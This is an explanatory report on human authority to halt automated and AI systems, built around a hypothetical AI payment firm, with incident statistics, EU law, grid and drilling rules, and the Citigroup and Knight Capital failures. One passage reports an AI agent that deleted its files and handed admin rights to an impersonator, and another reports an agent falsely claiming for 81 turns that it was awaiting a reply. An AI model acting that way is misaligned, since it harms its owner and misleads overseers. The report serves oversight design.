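It should also state what a needless stop would cost and that the firm accepts that cost. A two-hour hold on this queue would delay some payments and perhaps incur a few late fees. A night engineer who has to guess whether a stop will cost €500 or €500,000 will probably wait for someone else to decide.

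### Testing the entry

Perez analyses stops along four dimensions: what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. These dimensions partly overlap with the five conditions for a working halt but are better suited to finding gaps in a document. The entry above has a problem on each dimension.

The entry on what can be interrupted covers the money but gives too little detail about the supplier records. If the agents have replaced a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's, pausing them leaves the false details in place, and payment for the next correct invoice will go to the fraudster. The controller therefore has to restore the records before restarting the agents.

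Whether someone can interrupt a system may also depend on documents outside the register. The register may allow the duty engineer to telephone the bank at night, but banks act on instructions from people the customer has authorised. If the firm's bank mandate lists only the treasurer and the controller, the bank will refuse the engineer's instruction. An internal rule that nobody may revoke a credential without a change ticket would similarly block an engineer who didn't have one.

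A stop that anyone can trigger is also dangerous. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The bank should therefore check who is calling. For the queue hold, which is harmless and easy to reverse, speed matters more than checking the caller's identity.

The €200,000 trigger is reliable only if the figure comes from a reliable source. Perez warns that an AI system can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it. This can happen without sabotage, as it did with the agent that reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The firm should take the figure from the bank's records, which the agents cannot edit, rather than from the agents' log.

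The people best placed to notice a problem may not have the authority to stop the system. A clerk who deals with a supplier every week will probably recognise a wrong payment before the duty engineer does. California faced this problem in its refineries after a fire at Chevron's Richmond plant in 2012. Its rule now requires employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. The payment firm could let any employee ask for a hold and require the person with authority to give a written reason for refusing. It could even let every clerk in accounts payable hold the queue directly, since a wrong hold does so little harm.

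### How often the authority is missing

Perez's incident study suggests that gaps like these are common, since about 80 per cent of its 1,213 cases had no stop. He took the cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Of its 1,480 incidents, he set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and dropped 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm. He did not count a company's withdrawal of a system as a stop if the harm was already complete.

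No stop occurred in 972 of the incidents. In 340 of these, somebody had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but did not exist in usable form. Perez attributes 506 of these gaps to missing legal or institutional authority and 126 to missing technology. A stop did occur in 241 incidents. Only 32 of those stops were automatic cut-offs inside the system, and the rest were decisions by companies (76), government agencies (58), courts (41), and platforms or cloud providers (34).

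The reliability of these figures depends on the two language models that coded the incidents. The models agreed in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, and in about 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two coders always agree, was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Those values imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in roughly 63 and 41 per cent of cases. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five, so two models can evidently make the same mistake.

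The 80 per cent figure is fairly reliable as a description of the database, since resolving the disputed cases the other way raises it to about 86 per cent. The split between missing authority and missing technology is much less reliable, because Perez has no agreement figure for it and one of his coding rules counted deepfakes and similar material as gaps in legal authority. The evidence on agents is weaker still. Of the 30 incidents he found in which an agentic system lacked the technology for a stop, only six involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots. The payment firm cannot infer from six cases whether it is more likely to lack the technology for a stop or a person with the authority to use it.

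### What the law requires

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, standards and companies' own safety frameworks, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use, for instance by letting a regulator order a provider to suspend its chatbot. Vietnam's law allocates responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies may also require a suspension. Perez thinks none of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. His list leaves out some jurisdictions, and he says it is probably not exhaustive.

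The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, who develops a high-risk system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to supply the system so that its overseers can intervene or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use of the system if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk.

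A deployer could comply with the wording of these articles and still leave most of the register blank. The articles do not specify which post may order a halt, on what evidence, at what hours, or who decides on a restart. They leave "safe state" undefined, and "necessary authority" could mean anything between full discretion to order a halt and the right to raise a concern. Perez adds that no public authority may use the built-in stop itself, although regulators can restrict or recall systems by other means.

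The duties do not apply yet either. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list, so the firm in the example would probably have no legal duty to write its register.

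### Authority that managers take back

Giving operators authority in writing can have very little effect. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes the belief that operators have the authority to decide in its list of flawed assumptions. Operators may hold back because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to contradict it.

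One of its examples comes from Poland, where public job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, but some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up. An auditor who read only the rules would have concluded that the advisers could overrule the algorithm.

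The EDPS also cites the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to set grades in 2020, when about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. This is a weaker example of the same problem, since advisory groups do not normally have such power. It still shows why organisations should not assume that a committee can halt a system just because its remit mentions oversight.

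### Grid operators: power to act without approval

Electricity grids have a longer record of putting such authority in writing. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid. Its former standard PER-001, *Operating Personnel Responsibility and Authority*, allowed control-room staff to take the actions needed to keep the grid reliable "without obtaining approval from higher-level personnel" in their own company. Those actions can include cutting power to whole districts. The clause is close to the definition of halt authority, and it meant that staff did not have to use up the available time telephoning a director.

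To check compliance, reviewers visited each company every three years, read the job descriptions and operating procedures that set out the operators' authority, and interviewed the operators. Under the version published by Alberta's grid operator, AESO (2016), a letter, a "memo of authority" or a job description counts as evidence if it states the operators' authority to direct actions in real time. The payment firm could write such a memo on a single page. The memo would prove that somebody senior granted the authority on a certain date, but not that the operators know about it or believe it, so the interviews were the more informative part of NERC's process. A review every three years could still miss most of a lapse like the one at Peach Bottom.

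NERC has since retired PER-001. A later standard, TOP-001, requires each transmission operator company to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by instructing others. This gives the company the power to act but no longer states that the individual operator on duty needs no approval. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* separately requires certified operators in real-time control posts, but certification shows that they are competent, not that they may act without approval. Organisations that use grid standards as a model should probably keep PER-001's explicit wording on approval.

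### Offshore drilling: anyone may stop, one person restarts

American offshore drilling rules spread the authority much more widely. *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), a final rule from the US offshore safety regulator, BSEE, added stop-work authority (SWA) and ultimate work authority to the safety programme (SEMS) that every operator must have. Its section *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, reproduced by CustomsMobile and FindLaw, requires the company to give all personnel the authority to stop work "without fear of reprisal" when there is an imminent risk, meaning a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.

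According to *Ultimate Work Authority Requirements*, by the training provider OSHAcademy, one person on the facility makes the final decision to stop work, and the safety programme should define who holds this ultimate work authority at all times. Only this person may decide that the danger has passed and work can resume, and someone must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable. The *Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE), Far Detector Technical Design Report, Volume III* (2020) sets stricter conditions for restarting. Any worker on that American physics project may stop dangerous work, but restarting requires an investigation, a correction, and the agreement of both the project integration director and the safety manager.

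Hurwitz, writing in the trade magazine Offshore, traces stop-work authority to the workplace safety laws of the mid-twentieth century. Norway gives this authority to safety representatives, and Britain gives it to employees. The rules for the grid and the drilling rig probably differ because cutting power to a city does immediate harm, whereas pausing a lifting job usually only causes a delay. The grid rules therefore reserve the decision for trained operators. By that logic, the payment firm should let many people hold the queue but only a few block the bank account.

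Offshore operators must include a statement on stop-work authority in every job safety analysis, train new personnel on it during orientation, and review it at every safety meeting. Records of these steps show an auditor that the company told people about the authority. A written decision to restart work is better evidence that people use it, because it exists only if somebody stopped the work.

### Why people with the authority carry on

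Research on why workers don't use stop-work authority is less complete than the rules on it, and much of it consists of surveys and practitioners' impressions. *Stop-work authority*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation if they stopped work, so the rule's promise of no reprisal evidently doesn't reassure them. The article advises employers to thank people who stop work and to investigate every stop. New recruits will probably give more weight to what happens to the last person who stopped a job than to what they were told at orientation.

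The RAD Group, a consultancy, studied safety interventions in 2010, mainly in the oil and gas industry, and concluded that companies wrongly assume their employees know how to stop unsafe work. The claim comes from a press release that somebody reposted in *Deepwater Horizon*, an online forum thread, and a consultancy has an interest in finding a need for training. It is still plausible, because telling a more senior colleague to stop is awkward and a policy document doesn't provide the wording.

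Deference can also keep workers from using their authority to stop work. At a workshop that the US National Academies reported on in 2018, a speaker named Macrae said that oil workers in the Gulf of Mexico tended not to question authority. Most were local and had worked nowhere else, so habits passed from one generation to the next. Another speaker told the National Academies that workers lack confidence and tend to stop and call someone in the office when they see a problem. Calling after stopping the work does no harm, but a worker who calls first is asking for permission, even if the job description grants the authority to stop.

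Loyalty to the employer may have a similar effect in offices. EDPS describes a European Commission study by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), who ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more inclined to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The parallel is loose because the experiments covered individual decisions, not halts. But a payments supervisor who knows that a hold will annoy suppliers and colleagues faces the same kind of pressure.

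Interviews can uncover these reasons if the interviewer doesn't just ask whether people have the authority to stop, because they will recite the policy. A researcher on the podcast The Safety of Work explained how he traced decisions to stop work after a project had ended. He searched his fieldwork notes for jobs that workers had not completed, requests for help, and procedures that might have required a stop, then returned to interviews with operators and people close to them. Searching only for formal stops would have missed many of these cases.

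Someone checking the payment firm could do the same on a smaller scale. They would ask the duty engineer to describe the last night when the payments looked wrong, what happened next, and whom the engineer rang first. They would then ask the engineer's manager the same questions separately. If the engineer says "I'd ring the finance director before touching anything" and the manager says engineers are free to act, the register is wrong about who holds the authority.

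## Checking that the post is filled at every hour

A firm can have an accurate register and still have nobody at the controls on a particular night. It makes sense to run the easiest checks first, such as looking for gaps in the rota, because there is little point in phoning a duty engineer at 3 a.m. if none was scheduled for that hour.

### Comparing the rota with the running hours

The first check compares the system's log for the past month with the rota for the same month. For each hour in which the system acted, someone outside the team writes down the name of the person on the rota. Any hour without a name is a lapse. Lapses are most likely on public holidays, at shift changes, in the extra hour when the clocks go back, and during weekend runs added after the rota was written.

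The checker should also look for people who may have to do two jobs at once. In the payment firm's register, the on-call finance manager is the night deputy for holding the queue and also recovers settled payments. If the duty engineer doesn't answer during a serious error, the manager has to do both.

A reviewer can also check whether enough people share a post to fill it at every hour. A week has 168 hours, and an employee on a 40-hour contract is available for roughly 32 hours a week after holidays, sickness, training and handovers. Staffing one post around the clock therefore takes 5.25 people, or six in practice, who together supply 192 hours a week. If one of them resigns, the other five supply 160, so one eight-hour shift a week must be covered by overtime or go unfilled.

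This gives an outsider a quick test of any claim to round-the-clock staffing. If only three people share the post, each would have to work 56 hours every week of the year without a holiday, so either the post is sometimes empty or the firm is counting people who are on call at home. By the same calculation, the payment firm needs two payments supervisors to cover the 60 hours a week its register assigns to that role, and four IT duty engineers to cover the other 108.

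On-call cover is much cheaper. Four people can take a week each in turn, because the person on call may sleep or go out as long as they can get to a keyboard soon enough. The post counts as staffed, provided they can log in from wherever they are. But someone asleep at home will act only if an alarm or a colleague wakes them. If the alarm software fails, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003, an operator in the control room might still notice something odd, but an engineer at home can't. On-call cover therefore depends even more on regular test alarms.

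On-call cover also delays the response. If the engineer takes five minutes to wake and answer, ten to start a laptop and log in, and five to understand the problem, twenty minutes pass before they can act. A system that can do unacceptable harm within ten minutes needs somebody awake and on duty, or an automatic stop. The payment firm holds each payment for thirty minutes, so it can probably rely on on-call engineers at night, with only ten minutes to spare.

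### Leavers, deputies and logins

The next check is to compare the rota and the register with the personnel department's list of current staff. This makes it easy to spot people who have left, but people who have changed jobs within the firm are harder to spot because they are still on the list and their phone numbers still work. The checker should therefore ask each holder and deputy to confirm that they still hold the role and know which hours they cover. Comparing their holiday dates also helps, since a deputy who is away in the same week as the holder cannot cover for them.

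Each of them should then log in to the stop mechanism with their own account, from the device and place they would use in an emergency. For an on-call engineer, this means the laptop at home. They should go as far as the screen with the hold button, and the checker should confirm that the account has permission to press it, since an account can easily have permission to view the queue but not to stop it.

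Halt authority is unusually prone to this kind of failure because people rarely use it. Many organisations automatically disable accounts after some months of inactivity, which is sensible security but also removes access from people who have had no reason to stop anything. Passwords expire, and a new phone may lack the app that generates login codes. A monthly login finds these faults and keeps the account active. For stops outside its own software, the firm can ask the bank whose instructions it would accept tonight and compare the answer with the rota.

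### Calling holders at random hours

Everyone may pass these checks and still fail to pick up the phone at night. The remaining check is to ring them without warning.

International rescue services have checked for years whether their contact points respond. Cospas-Sarsat (2026), an intergovernmental programme that detects distress beacons by satellite, sends alerts to the official search-and-rescue contact points around the world that are responsible for receiving them. It began regular test messages in 2008 as part of an effort to deal with contact points that did not respond. A test succeeds only if the contact point sends back the requested reply, and an automatic acknowledgement doesn't count. In 2024 the programme's control centres tested 165 contact points. Eleven never replied, eight answered fewer than a fifth of their tests, and seventeen answered between a fifth and a half. Together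 these made up nearly 22 per cent of the contact points tested.

Dead lines, rather than absent people, probably caused some of those failures, because the centres often count telephone, fax and email checks as separate tests. According to Cospas-Sarsat (2024), the failure rate was about 25 per cent in 2018 and has stayed close to 20 per cent since 2020. Testing and publishing the results have therefore not solved the problem. Contact points that signed a written agreement with their control centre have generally improved, but those willing to sign may already have been trying to improve.

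The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a similar test for nuclear emergencies, called ConvEx-1. According to the IAEA's *Countering Nuclear Misinformation and Maintaining Public Trust*, the exercise tests the communication links to national contact points that must be available day and night, and how fast those contact points respond. Contact must be made within a set time, and the IAEA uses the same exercise to confirm the registered contact details.

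At the payment firm, someone outside the shift would pick one of the week's 168 hours at random, call the number in the register at that hour, and ask the holder to log in and read out how many payments are in the queue. A correct answer requires a person with a working login and access to the right screen. The caller would note when the call began, when somebody answered and when they gave the payment count. The record would include unanswered calls, even those with a good excuse, and successful calls, which Uber's spot-check records left out.

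The hour has to be drawn at random because a caller who chooses it will rarely pick 3 a.m. Holders shouldn't be able to predict the calls either. If there is exactly one call a week, a holder who takes it on Tuesday knows there won't be another that week. The caller can avoid this by giving every hour a 1 in 168 chance of a call, regardless of when the last one was. Some weeks will then have two calls and others none.

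The acknowledgement times matter as much as the share of calls answered. Each payment waits thirty minutes in the queue before it leaves, so an engineer who takes forty minutes to reach the queue is too late to stop the first ten minutes' worth of bad payments. The firm should set a limit in advance, perhaps twenty minutes from the first ring to reading out the number, and count anything slower as a miss. It should also check the slowest calls, because an average of four minutes can include two calls that took an hour.

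### How many calls are enough

If the post is covered for a share *p* of the hours, the chance that *n* calls at random times are all answered is *p*ⁿ. At 90 per cent coverage, 29 calls would all be answered only 4.7 per cent of the time, so a firm that gets 29 answers from 29 calls can rule out coverage below 90 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence. To rule out coverage below 99 per cent, it needs 299 answers from 299 calls, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 per cent. At one call a week, 29 calls take about seven months and 299 take nearly six years.

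The firm must also decide beforehand how it will treat a miss. If it allows one, it needs 46 calls to support the 90 per cent claim. If it stops at 29 and excuses the miss, the figure is meaningless.

Twenty-nine answered calls also establish little about night-time coverage. About ten of them will fall between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., and ten answered calls rule out only coverage below 74 per cent during those hours. A post is most likely to be empty at night, so the firm should probably sample those hours separately, with 29 night-time calls.

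Detecting serious lapses takes far fewer calls. A contact that answers half the time has a 3 per cent chance of answering five calls in a row. Five calls would almost certainly have exposed any one of the 36 worst contact points in the Cospas-Sarsat tests. An outsider with a week to judge a firm's claim can therefore still detect serious lapses, but cannot confirm that coverage is excellent.

### How long a lapse lasts before a check finds it

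The sampling figures describe average coverage. A firm also needs to know how long a new lapse would go unnoticed. That depends on the interval between checks, *T*, and the probability that a single check catches the lapse, *c*.

1. A lapse begins at a random moment between two checks, so the wait until the next check averages *T*/2.
2. Each check catches the lapse with probability *c*, so on average it takes 1/*c* checks to find it.
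3. The first of these comes after *T*/2. The other 1/*c* − 1 each add a full interval *T*.
4. The mean time to discovery is therefore *T*/2 + *T*(1/*c* − 1), which simplifies to *T*(1/*c* − 1/2).

For a call at a random hour, *c* is roughly the share of hours when the post is empty. The table compares weekly calls, quarterly calls and no checks, assuming that emergencies occur at random, on average once every two years.

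| When the post is empty | Weekly call | Quarterly call | Waiting for a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At all hours | 3.5 days | 6.5 weeks | 2 years |
| Every night, for eight hours | 2.5 weeks | 7.5 months | 6 years |
| One hour in ten | 9.5 weeks | 2.4 years | 20 years |

Quarterly calls are a reasonable way to find a post that nobody fills at all, but a poor way to find one that is empty only at night. They are close to useless for the case in the last row. Waiting for an emergency to reveal the gap is worse in every row.

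Unpredictable calls take longer to find a lapse than regular ones. If every hour has the same chance of a call and the average gap is *T*, the mean time to discovery becomes *T*/*c*, which is half an interval longer. For weekly calls the extra delay is three and a half days, which seems acceptable because unpredictable timing stops holders relaxing after each call.

The value of *c* also depends on the kind of check. A phone call would have woken the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom, and they could then have answered correctly, so *c* for that lapse would have been close to zero no matter how often someone called.

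The formula assumes that a lapse lasts until somebody finds it, but many lapses end by themselves. If cover fails for ten hours on one public holiday, a weekly random call has only a 6 per cent chance of falling within those hours. Random calls are good at finding lapses that persist, but for planned absences the firm has to look ahead in the rota, find out who will be covering, and check that person beforehand.

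### A rule that requires such tests

Financial regulation states these duties unusually explicitly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK kept it in domestic law after leaving the EU. Article 16 requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time during the hours when it sends orders to trading venues. This ties the post's staffing hours to the system's running hours, which are compared in the first check above.

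The trader in charge of the algorithm and either the firm's risk management function or an independent risk control function must both do the monitoring. The independent function may be an outside company, as long as it does not answer to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. The monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

The firm must also make sure that regulators and trading venues can reach its monitoring staff at all times. It must periodically test its communication channels, including its contact procedures outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time in an emergency. A firm would fail this test if a night clerk answered the phone at once but could not find anyone with the authority to act. Article 14 also requires the firm's continuity plans to allow for staff being unavailable, and the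 firm must test those plans every year.

The regulation sets a five-second limit for alerts, but requires staff only to respond "in a timely manner", and it doesn't define "periodically". A firm that rang its monitoring staff once a year, at a time they expected, could claim to comply. The annual self-assessment under Article 9 may expose such a weak test, but a firm that wants to know whether the post is filled has to choose its own interval between tests and time limit for responses.

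### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

An incident at Citigroup's London trading business shows how a post can be officially staffed by people who are at work and awake without the alerts reaching anyone who acts on them. Two British regulators investigated, and the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) give largely the same account.

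On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The order system displayed 711 warnings in one window that showed 18 at a time, and the trader did not scroll through them before overriding those that could be overridden. Limits that no trader could override stopped $248 billion. Another $7 billion did not reach the trading algorithm, partly because some markets were closed. The remaining $189 billion went to the algorithm, which was to sell it in small portions over the day.

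Automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion while the selling continued. The trader cancelled the rest at 09:10:30, about fourteen minutes after the order went in. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

The Algorithmic Service Desk normally monitored orders like this one, but it was on scheduled leave. At 08:48, eight minutes before the order, it handed over to the Electronic Execution desk, which usually monitored trading for outside clients. Within six seconds of the order reaching the algorithm, the monitoring screen showed 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million. Staff could also see on the screen that they all came from one trader. The covering desk didn't escalate the alerts. While the market fell, its staff phoned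 other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. They learned that their own firm was involved only when a senior manager told them after the cancellation.

Citigroup had set up a second, independent monitoring team in 2018 to meet the regulatory requirement. That team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts about the basket. The trader found the mistake at 09:07, while checking a junior colleague's work on a different screen, and then cancelled the order. The monitoring team escalated the matter by emailing the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the cancellation. The desk did not reply, and the team followed up four hours later.

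Neither regulator links the missed alerts or the late email to the bank holiday or to a shortage of staff. They mention the leave to explain why a different desk was watching, and they criticise that desk for not acting on the alerts. In *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, the law firm Linklaters advises firms to ensure adequate monitoring cover during scheduled leave, which is sensible but is the law firm's own lesson from the case.

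Most of the checks described so far would have found nothing wrong that morning. The rota comparison would have shown a covering desk, and if someone had phoned at 08:50, a competent person would presumably have answered. It would have been better to show the covering staff a screen of typical alerts from the firm's own trading desks and ask what they would do. The FCA notes that they did not usually monitor suspended orders from those desks, and that the handover rested on "a general understanding". Unfamiliarity may not fully explain what went wrong, though. In 2018, when the same desk was responsible for the alerts on this screen, it overlooked one about a rejected sale until the closing auction had ended, which cost $2.7 million. The software did not rank alerts by size at the time, so staff worked through them in sequence.

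A year before the basket error, the firm had a different failure, in which the monitoring staff received no alerts. In January 2021 its technicians switched off a duplicate check, and a bug disabled several other controls as well. Nobody noticed for four months. One afternoon in May, the firm's software began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second. The exchange spotted the problem and told the firm. An IT team asked the Electronic Execution desk for approval before cancelling the order, and by the time it did so the software had generated more than a million orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority does not record how long the approval took. The IT team could evidently operate the stop mechanism but did not act as if it had halt authority, so the stop depended on somebody being at the other desk to approve it.

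The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £62 million for many weaknesses in its controls. They treated the lack of an absolute limit on the value of a whole basket as the main failure, since such a limit would have blocked the order before anyone had to monitor it. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. *FCA Warns Firms Of Failings In Algorithmic Trading Controls* (Davidson, 2025) reports that the FCA was still finding poor record-keeping at other trading firms, and compliance staff who lacked oversight of the controls.

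### Making absence stop the system

Railways deal with absence more directly. On many trains the driver has to keep a pedal or handle pressed, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. This stops the train if the driver leaves the cab or collapses, unless the driver's body holds the pedal down. A vigilance device covers that case by showing a light or sounding a buzzer at intervals, often of about a minute. The driver then has to press a button within a few seconds or the train brakes. On some trains, using the controls also counts as a response.

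Such a device makes an absence noticeable, as an approval role does, and it greatly shortens the time to discovery. If the payment software prompted the duty engineer to confirm their presence every thirty minutes and held the queue when no answer came, an empty post would go unnoticed for fifteen minutes on average, compared with three and a half days for weekly calls.

The weakness is that people learn to respond by reflex. A driver who has pressed the same button thousands of times can do it while drowsy or distracted, and may pass a signal at danger a moment later. A correct response shows that someone was present and able to move a hand, but not that they were looking at the track. The Uber operator in Tempe could have pressed a button every minute while still watching most of her television show.

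Designers can make the reflex harder to form by varying the interval, or by asking for something that requires looking at the system. The payment software could prompt the engineer to enter the total sent in the past half hour, from the bank's page. That is better evidence than pressing a button, but an engineer who does it sixteen times a shift will soon be able to copy the number without wondering whether it is ten times too large.

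An engineer who steps away briefly and misses a confirmation will also halt the payments, though this does little harm. Where a halt is expensive or dangerous, the first missed response should call the deputy instead, and the system should stop only if the deputy doesn't answer either. The firm also needs to count missed responses. If the queue stops every other night because nobody confirms in time, someone will eventually write a script to confirm automatically, and the check will no longer show whether anyone is on duty.

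## Drills: testing that the stop works in time

A firm needs a drill to find out, without waiting for an emergency, whether its on-call engineer could stop a run of bad payments before the money left the firm. In the drill, someone stages a harmful event and times the response. A 3 a.m. phone call in which the engineer reads out the number of payments in the queue shows only that the post is filled.

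### Timing the five stages

The time to halt divides into five stages.

1. Detection lasts from the start of the harmful event until an alarm or a person picks it up.
2. Notification lasts until the holder of the halt authority knows about it.
3. Decision lasts until the holder chooses to stop the system.
4. Action lasts until the holder has given every command that the stop requires.
5. Confirmation lasts until someone has checked, from a source outside the system, that the effects have ceased.

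An observer can measure all five by noting six clock times. The first is often hard to establish after a real incident, but in a drill the observer plants the fault and knows when it began.

For a drill, the payment firm could set up a dummy supplier whose bank account belongs to the firm, so that even a failed drill loses no money. At 2:10 a.m., the observer would queue a second payment for one of this supplier's invoices, marked as an instant transfer.

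| Stage | What happens | Clock | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A check for duplicate payments, which runs every ten minutes, raises an alarm | 2:10 to 2:19 | 9 |
| Notification | The alarm rings the duty engineer, who wakes and answers | 2:19 to 2:24 | 5 |
| Decision | The engineer starts a laptop, logs in and recognises the duplicate | 2:24 to 2:39 | 15 |
| Action | The engineer holds the queue and pauses the agents | 2:39 to 2:41 | 2 |
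| Confirmation | The engineer compares the queue with the bank's page | 2:41 to 2:45 | 4 |

The total is 35 minutes. Payments leave the queue after 30 minutes, so the duplicate went out at 2:40, a minute before the engineer finished. The firm had expected ten minutes to spare because it had allowed twenty minutes for the engineer to answer, log in and understand the problem, and none for the other stages. Running the duplicate check every minute would have saved at least eight minutes at almost no cost, whereas telling engineers to hurry would achieve little.

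A drill can also show that an alarm goes off too late, however fast people respond. The firm's €200,000 trigger relies on the bank's records, which include only payments that have already left the queue, so it cannot go off until at least thirty minutes after the first bad payment was ready. It can limit the loss from instant transfers but not prevent it. The firm should add a second alarm based on the total value of payments waiting in the queue.

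The consequence horizon can change with the hour too. The firm can cancel ordinary transfers until midnight, so it has ten hours to stop one sent at 2 p.m. and five minutes to stop one sent at 11:55 p.m. Some drills should take place at the time of day when the horizon is shortest.

The firm should compare the horizon with the total time from each drill, rather than with an average. If four drills take 20 minutes and a fifth takes 40, the average of 24 minutes can fall within the horizon even though one stop in five came too late.

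### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software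 reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with that flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, with no counter to stop it.

From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails with the router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. When trading opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit, raised no alarms and lagged when volumes were high. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones came from.

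Technology staff looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

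Knight could have started to detect the problem 89 minutes before it caused harm, but the emails went to people who had no reason to treat them as alarms. Once the harm began, Knight seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes deciding whether to halt the system, although the SEC gives no timings within that period. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

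Spread evenly over 45 minutes, the loss comes to about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a halt five minutes after the open would have limited the loss to roughly $51 million and saved about $409 million. The saving would probably have been larger, because only one server was faulty at first. If the loss grew in proportion to the number of faulty servers, and the attempted fix came halfway through, the first five minutes cost only about $11 million and a halt would have saved nearly $450 million. Heavy trading at the open may have made the early minutes more expensive than this estimate, but on any plausible assumption an early halt would have avoided most of the loss.

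If detection, notification, action and confirmation take a minute each, a five-minute limit leaves the holder one minute to decide, which is too short to diagnose a faulty router. The holder would have to disconnect it without knowing what was wrong. That would have been hard for the broker's staff, because disconnecting interrupts customers' orders and they had no figure for the loss in front of them. The decision is much easier if the firm has already agreed a rule, for instance that staff disconnect the router whenever an account exceeds its limit and nobody can explain why within a minute.

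An automatic stop would have been faster still. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At the average rate, the positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the limit within about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it evidently knew how to build them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, about as much as it lost in seventy seconds at the average rate.

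### From a meeting to a live stop

The easiest drill to run is a discussion exercise, or tabletop, in which the holder and colleagues talk through a scenario step by step. Knight could have run one in an afternoon. Someone would have said that it was 9:31, positions were piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, and nobody knew why, then asked who would disconnect the router and when. Staff had no written answer, so the exercise would probably have exposed the gap within minutes. It wouldn't have shown how long disconnecting the router took. People in a meeting room also tend to describe what they ought to do, and they have already been told that something is wrong.

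In a separate test environment, engineers can abruptly halt a copy of the system, overload it or corrupt its data without hurting anyone. But the test can miss faults in the real system, because engineers build the copy to match what they believe they have installed. A copy of Knight's router would presumably have had the new software on all eight servers and passed the test.

A live stop halts the real system, if only for a few minutes. When staff know the time in advance, it tests the stop mechanism, the holder's access and the restart, but barely tests the alarm and the decision because everyone is waiting for the signal. An unannounced live stop can test all five stages.

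| Kind of drill | What it can establish | What it leaves untested | Cost and main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Whether people agree on who decides, and on what evidence | Every technical step, and all the timings | A few hours of staff time; people recite the policy |
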